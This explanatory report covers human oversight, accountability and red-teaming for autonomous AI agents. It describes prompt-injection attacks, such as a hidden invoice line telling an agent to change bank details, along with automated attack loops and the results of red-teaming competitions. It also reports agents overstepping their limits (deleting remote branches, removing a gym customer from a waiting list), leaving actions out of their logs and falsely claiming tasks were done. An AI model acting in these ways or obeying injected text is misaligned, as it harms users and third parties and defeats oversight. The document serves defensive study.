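# Human review and red-teaming in the deployment of autonomous AI agents

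## What is decided when an organisation puts an AI agent to work?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans and uses tools to take actions such as sending messages, running code, changing records or making payments. Organisations that deploy agents seek assurance from automated tests, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail so that someone can fix or weigh the failure) and the judgement of people who will be accountable for the result. Those people make two kinds of decision that are easy to confuse. They decide whether the agent should go into use at all and, once it is running, they repeatedly decide whether to allow a particular action, such as a payment or an email.

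### What an agent is

Definitions of an AI agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that most agents can plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, is stricter and requires a language model that keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes plans of several steps, calls outside tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step. Ordinary automation, such as a payroll script, can also act without approval, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote, whereas an agent's model generates the steps as it works. According to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a chatbot generates text, while an agent also turns a user's intent into procedures that change something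 in the world.

An AI agent works in a cycle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this cycle into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The model only produces output such as text. The surrounding software, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that output, runs them and returns the results to the model. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, also place permissions and approval gates in the harness. An organisation that releases an agent therefore releases a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and harness, and a change to any of them can change what the agent does.

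A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, with its instructions, steps, tool calls and results. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the middle of a trajectory is a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation.

Suppose a manufacturer gives an agent access to its supplier mailbox. The agent reads incoming mail, matches invoices to purchase orders, answers questions about delivery dates and uses a company account to pay what is due. One run might start with an emailed invoice and end with a bank transfer eleven tool calls later.

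### Why releasing one is different

If a chatbot misreads an invoice, someone at the company gets a wrong answer and still has a chance to notice, but an agent that misreads it goes on to pay the supplier. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) states that a language model may give an incorrect answer, while an agent may also use the wrong tool, expose sensitive information or act outside its approved scope.

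Some of an agent's errors are easy to fix. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation, which is harder to undo. Actions that create a contract or a sale are harder still to undo, because other people start relying on them. A mistaken payment may be recoverable, depending on the recipient.

Open-ended tool use makes an agent's possible errors hard to list in advance. Testers of conventional payments software can check its functions one by one, but an agent with a mailbox, a contract archive and a payment tool can combine them in sequences that nobody anticipated, and every step may be within its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example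 of a company that grants an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it applies the patch and deletes the logs.

The agencies also warn that identical prompts can produce different actions, because the model's output is partly random and because the context or the surrounding systems may have changed. Zhou and colleagues add that models often work out a long procedure afresh each time instead of executing it consistently. So an agent that handles an invoice correctly in testing may handle the same invoice differently next week.

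The mail itself can also carry a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. For example, an attacker could add a line in white type to an invoice, telling the agent that the supplier's bank details have changed and that it should update them before paying. A clerk would not see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may treat it as an instruction.

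### Sign-off, approval and later review

Release sign-off is a named person's decision that an agent may go into use, or may have more freedom than before. At the manufacturer, the head of finance might make this decision, including which mailbox the agent reads, which account it pays from and how much it may pay on its own, say €5,000. Raising that limit six months later is also a release sign-off, even though it involves no new software.

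Run-time approval is a person's yes or no to a single action or plan while the agent is working. For example, an invoice for €18,000 arrives from a supplier that changed its bank details last week, and the harness holds the payment until an accounts clerk approves or rejects it. The clerk did not choose the agent or its permissions and may see little more than the request on the screen.

That pause can be enforced by system-level controls or requested in the prompt. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA prefers system-level controls because the model may bypass or "forget" an instruction in the prompt. The organisation also can't rely on the agent to know when to ask. *Agents of Chaos*, a study published in February 2026, found agents that could send email, run commands and manage files but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when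 to defer to their owner. Newer models may do better, but a payment limit in the harness applies whether or not the agent recognises that it should ask.

Review after the fact starts once an action has taken effect. An internal auditor might read a sample of the month's trajectories, or someone might investigate a supplier's complaint that the agent rejected a valid invoice. The review may lead to a refund, an apology or a lower limit, but it comes too late to stop a payment from going out.

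An oversight policy sets out when an agent may act alone and when a person must step in. IMDA describes a range of policies, from having a person approve every action to letting the agent finish its task, after which people may audit it. Dayos, a Singapore software company whose case IMDA publishes, uses different levels of oversight for different requests. Before its agent for internal IT requests went live, the company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix before it runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The case study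 reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rate, so readers cannot tell from it how well the policy works.

IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Such oversight is also less safe than it sounds, because people are subject to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many routine requests, and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than the evidence warrants. For example, a clerk who has approved two hundred correct payments is prone to both.

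The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious than IMDA about what to delegate. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out paying suppliers. Their scenario of a procurement agent shows why. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when it is first deployed. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions carry a trusted agent's identity. The organisation had not revisited its decision to release the agent, nobody else had to approve the payments, and any later reviewer would have started from misleading records.

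### What the evidence has to answer

An automated check is any test, rule or classifier that passes or blocks an agent or an action without a person deciding. Before release, the manufacturer might run the agent on 500 old invoices and compare the results with the known correct handling. Once the agent is running, a rule might block any payment to an account not on the supplier list. These checks show whether the agent works in the respects that somebody thought to specify.

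Two rates describe how well a check, or a human approver, tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions let through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions blocked. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 payments, of which 20 are dangerous, and a check blocks 15 of the dangerous payments and 300 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and its false-alarm rate is 300 in 9,980, or about 3%. Even at this low false-alarm rate, a clerk who reviews the blocked payments will see 20 harmless ones for every dangerous one, which is how approval fatigue develops.

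Red-teaming instead looks for ways to make the agent fail. A red team would send the invoice with the hidden line, pose as a supplier, or press the agent over a week of emails to pay early. Someone still has to decide what to do about the findings. Bousetouane, whose company develops software for evaluating agents, argues that a red-team report can reveal unsafe behaviour without settling whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that a high test score is likewise one input to the release decision.

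Accountability review is the examination of an agent's decisions by someone who would have to justify them to those affected. The reviewer asks whether the decisions are defensible, meaning that the organisation can show authority, reasons and evidence that the people entitled to ask could examine. If the agent has put off paying a small supplier for three months, each delay may comply with the payment terms, but the purchasing manager may still be unable to justify the delays to the supplier. A decision can pass the checks without being defensible, partly because most checks cover one step at a time. They can miss a cumulative violation, which is a breach visible only when several steps, each permitted, are read together. For example, if the agent pays for a single €12,000 order in three payments of €4,000, each payment falls under the €5,000 limit and none goes to the clerk.

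An organisation can carry out accountability review before any harm occurs by running the agent in shadow mode, where it works on real inputs but its actions are blocked from taking effect. The manufacturer's agent, for example, could prepare payments for a month without any reaching the bank, and the purchasing manager could read those trajectories before anyone signs the release.

### Where the practices came from

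Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) traces the name "red team" to that period. Computer security had its own version by 1971, when the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against the Multics operating system. The CyberWire's *First principles red team blue team operations* credits Anderson's 1972 report with the basic method still used by penetration testers, who break into systems to find their flaws.

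A red team's usefulness depends on its place in the organisation as well as its skill at attacking. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) judged the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence to the surrounding bureaucracy, and others were so far removed from decisions that they had little influence. One long-lived success was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. Its team had access to the details and was free to criticise, and it reported to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management and could order corrections.

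The board counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams too. In AI the term usually has a narrower meaning. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, define it as adversarially probing generative AI systems to surface harms. The 228 exercises and methods they reviewed have little in common. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and instructions ranged from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with a list of subcategories. A head of finance who hears that an agent "has been red-teamed" therefore learns little without seeing the instructions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should also test the parts of a system that are not AI, as security teams do. That seems right for a payments agent, whose weak point may well be the mailbox.

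Sign-off comes from IT departments, which have long required approval before a software change goes live, often from a change advisory board whose members sit outside the team that wrote it. One purpose is segregation of duties, which means that someone other than the author must approve a change so that no one person controls it from start to finish. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes. Such review did slow delivery, which led teams to release larger and riskier batches. DORA recommends peer review supported by automated tests, with the board kept for decisions that weigh business risk against speed. These findings are a good reason to doubt that sign-off adds safety by itself. It is less clear how far they apply to AI agents, because a team can often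 roll back a bad software change, while some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Banks developed independent validation for the statistical models behind their financial decisions. American supervisors set out their approach in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other federal agencies. Under the guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell those concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get changes made. A footnote excludes generative and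 agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and refers banks to their own risk management instead. A bank that wants to release a payments agent can still use the method, but has to work out for itself how to apply it.

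## How can an agent's decision pass every automated check and still be impossible to defend?

An agent's decision can pass every automated check and still be impossible to defend in at least five ways. Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, or the agent can do more than its user authorised. It can reach its goal by means that nobody would approve, or leave no usable record of its reasons. Finally, a person can sign a decision without reviewing it. That failure is much older than AI agents, and there is a well-documented case in health insurance.

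### Permitted steps, forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request passes any check that looks only at the request. But sending the file would violate the user's original instruction, because the agent put raw rows in it several steps earlier.

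The paper distinguishes local from cumulative violations. A reviewer can recognise a local violation from the proposed tool call and its details, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has prohibited. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by relating the proposed call to earlier events or to the material that went into a file. A list of prohibited recipients stops the bad transfer, but it does not help with report.csv, because the auditor is supposed to receive something.

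Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to detect both. It records the agent's tool calls and their effects directly and never relies on the agent's own account of them. For each file it keeps a lineage, which is the set of sources from which the file may derive. When the agent reads inputs z₁ to zₖ and writes a new file z′, the monitor applies this rule:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits the lineage of everything the agent read to make it, including anything the agent didn't copy. So the lineage of report.csv includes the raw rows, as would the lineage of any later file the agent made from it.

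Before a consequential action *a*, the monitor takes the user's policy P and the current state S, which includes a graph G of where each file came from. It works out Φ(S, a), the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it. The verdict V(P, S, a) then has one of three values:

- U (unknown), if G is incomplete for this action, so that the monitor lacks the evidence to judge;
- B (violation), if G is complete and Φ(S, a) violates P;
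- A (allowed), otherwise.

For report.csv, the combined effect is that the agent sends the auditor a file made from raw invoice rows. The policy allows only totals, so the verdict is B. If the agent had made the file with a tool that the monitor could not observe, the verdict would be U. A check with only two verdicts has to count such a gap as either safe or a violation. An ordinary permission rule counts it as safe, even though nobody decided that it should.

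This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. The manufacturer's agent could split one order into payments below its limit because the supplier sent three part-invoices.

### More than the user authorised

A single step can also be indefensible when the agent has permission to take it but nobody asked for it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from Anthropic's internal log of incidents with its coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on code that can be stored on one person's machine or on a remote server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

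Anthropic gives three reasons why a check should block the deletion of the remote branches: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Access controls would not normally test for any of these, because they establish what an account can do, and an agent working through an engineer's account can usually delete whatever the engineer can. If a colleague lost work and asked who had decided to delete it, the user could truthfully say they had asked for something else.

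In another example, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager: the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. Under the company's working rule, the user's request sets what is authorised, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This rule is strict, since agents are meant to choose some steps on their own, and how much it forbids depends largely on how broadly one reads the request.

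### The right result by the wrong means

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published a notice about an incident that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

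The agent completed its user's task, so a test of whether it booked the class would have passed. The booking system evidently accepted the changes too. ASD calls this specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

The user's intention is only part of the problem, because the customer who lost the place had the strongest complaint and had never dealt with the agent or agreed to anything. Even if the user had watched the agent and approved each step, the removal would have been just as hard to justify to that customer. ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where third-party services or other users may be involved, but approval protects strangers only if the approver considers their interests.

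### No usable record of the reasons

Sometimes a decision may have been good, but nobody can tell. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, check whether it complied with policy and attribute responsibility. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls the opposite situation "audit opacity", where a security team cannot establish which documents an agent read, which messages it sent, or on whose authority and with what approvals it acted.

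An organisation that keeps logs may still be unable to defend an agent's decision, because the agent's own log can be incomplete. In a worked example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's log shows three emails, while a gateway, a separate system that all the messages pass through, shows four. If the agent leaves out an email that nobody authorised, its log can look exactly like that of an agent that followed the rules, and an automated check that reads the log will pass it. Agents often record their own approvals as well, so a logged confirmation is poor evidence that anyone gave one.

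The paper's remedy is for an auditor to compare the agent's log with a record that the audited party cannot alter and that covers every event of its kind in the period. The auditor looks for logged emails that were never sent and sent emails that the agent never logged. The example is constructed, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a live red-teaming study in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise.

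Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not include its reasons. Under the five-plane architecture, each record shows who acted, under what authority, on which resources, under which policy clauses and with what outcome. That explains why the system allowed an action, but not why the agent chose it. If the manufacturer's agent rejects an invoice and the supplier asks why, the purchasing manager can confirm from the record that the agent was allowed to reject invoices, but can't tell whether it misread the delivery date.

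*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) warns, however, that the reason a language model states may not be the one that produced its decision, because the model generates explanations to sound plausible. Baum and colleagues point out that even a million correct, machine-readable justifications are useless for oversight if no human can read them.

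### A signature without a review

In 2023 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), which was not an AI agent, compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary and flagged mismatches. Cigna's medical directors, who were doctors, then signed the denials in batches.

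Many American states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents that journalists examined, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the PxDx system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. A check for a doctor's signature on each denial would have passed them all.

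Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In its published reply, Cigna describes a simple matching of codes, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already received. Cigna says it pays 94% of these claims automatically and that medical directors review those where the codes do not match. The treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code, or appeal.

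These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If Cigna paid 94% of the claims in those two months, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims, and the high approval rate doesn't show how much attention doctors gave the denials. None of the four specific Cigna objections that ProPublica later listed concerned the number of denials or the 1.2 seconds. The dispute is over whether what the doctors did in that time counts as a review.

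The courts have not settled the question. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California reasoned that doctors who allegedly averaged 1.2 seconds a request could not even oversee the system. At that stage the court had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It also found, on Cigna's evidence, that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. In a joint stipulation of August 2026, the parties proposed a schedule in which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027.

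### What it means to defend a decision

Defending a decision means justifying it to someone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a work of public administration scholarship, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a professional association or a journalist. It need not have appointed or instructed the actor.

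Bovens describes account-giving as usually having three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and why, the forum questions the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, and the forum passes judgment. Openness alone does not amount to account-giving, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a particular forum. If the manufacturer published every trajectory its agent produced, the supplier who had waited three months for payment could read all of them, but nobody would be obliged to reply to the supplier.

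Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of punishment. Bovens includes it but prefers the word "consequences", since an ombudsman who cannot impose a penalty may still secure redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and states that there is no accountability without sanction. Kun takes Magna Carta as a historical model. It allowed any four of 25 elected barons to bring an offence to the king and claim immediate redress, backed by the threat of force. For AI, Kun suggests that the forum can question a party responsible for the system, and that its judgement should lead to changes in the system as well as penalties for past conduct.

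An agent can contribute to this process by producing an explanation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what software agents would need in order to give and demand accounts themselves. Organisations still need a person who can be made to reconsider, which is what matters most to an aggrieved supplier.

Baum and colleagues describe the person's side of the relationship as answerability, which they separate from blame. A person is answerable when she owes reasons to someone in a position to demand them. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Over about a week, the agent's refusals cut a student off from supervision, though no single refusal looks wrong. When the student complains, the head of the group might justify the pattern by showing that her other commitments were more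 urgent. Or she might offer an excuse, conceding that her instructions should have singled out supervision but arguing that she could not reasonably have known this. She could also reply that the agent did not cause the harm, or that her role did not require her to prevent it. If none of these replies is available, she owes an acknowledgement or an apology. Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

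The student is entitled to demand an answer because the head of the group had a duty to protect the student's interests, among others. The head still owes the student an answer even if she cannot reconstruct why the agent declined the meetings. An organisation therefore cannot escape the duty to answer by keeping poor logs, though poor logs may leave it able to offer only an apology.

More controversially, Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for the harm even if she made no mistake. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had the opportunity, at the time, to respond to the reasons against what they were doing. The reply is that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. This seems right for someone who chose to delegate the work and set the terms, particularly since owing an explanation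 is a lighter burden than owing damages. But the account is about one person supervising agents, and Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it covers a principal that is an institution. A company, for example, has to decide which of its employees must give the explanation.

### Questions to put to a trajectory

A reviewer who wants to know whether a decision is defensible can ask what the affected person would ask. Five questions cover most of it:

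1. Who authorised it? The answer should name a person, or a rule that a person adopted, with authority over this particular action. It is not enough that the agent's account was able to perform it.
2. For what reasons? The organisation should be able to state them in terms that the affected person could dispute. One way to test a stated reason is to change the facts it refers to. If the agent says it rejected an invoice for lack of an order number, a rerun with the number added should end differently. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* calls this property self-faithfulness.
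3. On what evidence? The reviewer needs some record that the agent did not write, and needs to know which facts the agent observed and which it assumed.
4. Who may contest it? This includes people who have never dealt with the agent, such as the gym customer. They need to find out about the decision and have somewhere to take a complaint.
5. What remedy exists? Cranefield and Oren take four from earlier work on public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, compensating for harm and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. If nobody can undo the action, correction may be impossible and the others have to carry more of the weight.

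The questions also work on decisions by people and simple software. In ProPublica's main case, Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician. A medical director had signed the refusal, so the first question could be answered with a name. The stated reason was that the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. As for evidence, former employees said that doctors did not see patient records in PxDx reviews. Van Terheyden contested the decision, but an internal Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The refusal had a signature and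 a route of appeal, but the reasons and evidence behind it were too weak to defend it.

### Is it only a missing check?

For each of the failures above, one can describe a rule that would have stopped it. For example, the monitor could have tracked the file's origins, and the agent could have needed permission to delete remote branches. A sceptical engineer could therefore say that each failure shows only that somebody forgot to write a check.

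The objection is strongest for cumulative violations. Hossain and colleagues wrote the missing check, a monitor that remembers earlier steps, and tested it in scripted scenarios with two small language models. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without its memory it detected only 16, so most of its detections depended on reading steps together. When the system blocked every action that the monitor judged a violation or unknown, the number of malicious runs, out of 120, that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

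The check still depends on a full view of what the agent does and on the user's own restriction, and it can supply neither. With only partial records, detection fell to 51 of 80 violations, and blocking the unknowns reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 77%. The monitor could stop report.csv because somebody had said "summary totals only". When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's policy, it found 30 of the 80 violations and raised three times as many false alarms.

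Anthropic has written a classifier that compares an agent's proposed actions with the user's messages to catch actions the user did not authorise. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

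The classifier ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may judge consent more accurately. But if the user never thought about remote branches, there is no decision for even a perfect classifier to detect. The most it could do is stop the agent and ask the user to decide. Better classifiers can therefore help with excesses that someone has foreseen and with cases where they detect the need to ask, but someone with authority must still make the decision.

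Checks work well against unacceptable means that have already been seen. The gym could fix its booking system, and a developer could forbid agents from altering other customers' bookings. Writing the rule beforehand is harder. A broad rule against disadvantaging other people would also stop an agent from booking the last place in a class, which is fair. Telling this apart from altering someone else's booking requires understanding what a waiting list is for, and there is no complete list of the ways a shortcut can wrong somebody. More capable agents are also likely to find shortcuts that whoever wrote the rules did not think of. The objection therefore holds for known cases but not for new ones.

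Missing records are partly an engineering problem. Software can confirm that a record exists, that nobody has altered it and that it matches the gateway. It can also test the stated reasons by changing the facts and rerunning the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The system uses a logic solver to reach its decision, so changing the conditions it names as decisive always reverses the result. But this guarantee applies only to a formal version of the patient's record and the trial's rules, and the language model that translates them may make mistakes. A reason can also be true without being a good one. An agent might accurately report that it delayed a small supplier's invoices because small suppliers rarely complain. The purchasing manager would then have a complete record of the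 decision but no way to defend it.

The objection fails when a doctor signs without reviewing the case. Cigna already sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. A different measure, such as a minimum of one minute per claim, would expose the fastest signers, but a doctor can let a minute pass without opening the file. Better software could judge the claim itself and might make fewer mistakes than a hurried doctor, but the signature certified that a doctor had considered the case, and that would still be untrue. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that a closed list of rules is inadequate if it hides the considerations behind it, even if it gives the right result in each case. A patient who disputes a denial needs somebody who knows those considerations and can change the decision if they do not fit the patient's case.

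## How are AI agents red-teamed, and what do people find that automated attacks miss?

A red-team exercise on an agent begins with a description of the attacker and ends with new attacks on the repaired system. In between, programs try large numbers of attacks, and people look for kinds of attack that nobody has programmed. In October 2025, people could still break defended agents that a strong automated attack could not. By July 2026, a program from OpenAI was beating people in scenarios that somebody had already set up. People still have to decide which scenarios to set up, and whether to look for agent decisions that are secure but that nobody could justify.

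### Choosing an attacker and a harm

The red team first writes down who the attacker is and what that attacker can reach. For the manufacturer's payments agent, the most obvious attacker is a stranger who can email the supplier mailbox. A supplier's employee who can alter genuine invoices has better access, and one of the manufacturer's own employees who can edit the supplier list has better access still. If the agent resists the stranger, that is weak evidence that it would resist the other two.

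*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lets its attacker change one tool response, such as a search result, or a few ordinary files, such as a downloaded market report. The attacker cannot change the user's standing instructions to the agent and has a limited number of practice attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave attackers more information, showing them the whole conversation up to the point of attack and the exact action they had to bring about. A real attacker would have to discover both, so the paper treats its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Security researchers normally give attackers such advantages so that a defence doesn't look strong only because the attacker knew little about it.

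Next the team chooses which harms to test for and decides how to recognise each one. "The agent pays an account that is not on the supplier list" is a usable definition because a program can check it against the payment record. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's legitimate work. In one of their scenarios, an agent that sorts email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. Marking email as read is part of the agent's job, so it might look less suspicious to the agent than a request to delete every file.

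### Attacking by program and by hand

An automated attack usually works in a loop. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built a search attack in which a language model writes several candidate injections and a program runs them against the agent. A second model scores each result from one to ten. The program then shows the first model some earlier attempts, with their scores and the agent's responses, and asks for better ones. It can make up to 800 attempts in each scenario. Another of their attacks uses reinforcement learning to update the attacking model itself based on what works.

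A program can spend the night trying the same bank-detail fraud in several languages, file formats and disguises on every type of invoice the manufacturer receives. But it can also learn to score well without exposing a weakness that matters. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers, whose goal was to make a model print a particular phrase, learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, because language models tend to echo repetition. This raised the score but showed little about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

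Attack programs also tend to settle on one trick. Wallace and colleagues found this when they trained an attacker against a single defending model, and they got more varied attacks by training against many. Many rewordings of one injection may reveal only one weakness. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that red-teaming should aim for substantially different attacks as well as a high success rate, because developers need the variety to build and test defences.

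People are slower and less consistent than programs, and according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) they can also miss routes of attack. The review favours combining automation with human strategy. At the manufacturer, a program could vary the hidden line in an invoice while a person poses as a supplier for a week, getting the agent to grant a small exception and then using it to support a larger request. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their program was trained less on attacks that span several turns.

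### People against programs

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. The competition had 44 scenarios and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make the agents leak confidential information, adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to experts.

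More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of target behaviour. Participants did much better when they hid instructions in material that the agent would read (27.1% of sessions succeeded) than when they wrote to the agent directly (5.7%). For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. This puts agents that read documents such as invoices at risk, although later models have proved much harder to attack.

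The competition shows that people can break agents, but not whether programs would have found the same failures. Nasr and colleagues tested this more directly in October 2025. They attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content from a model). Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but those tests used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One model trained to resist injections let through 2% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, and 96% of the adapted ones.

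They also held a human competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, people and the search attack faced the same defences on the same models. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and it counted as broken if any one succeeded. The program had one run per scenario and would probably have done better with several. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The experiment shows that a crowd could find weaknesses that a single automated run missed in nearly a third of the scenarios, but not that a typical person attacks better than a program.

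The results of a red-teaming competition may depend on a few participants. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes in wording. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five, including the largest, each came from a single participant. An organisation that hires three competent testers may therefore find much less than a competition's results would suggest.

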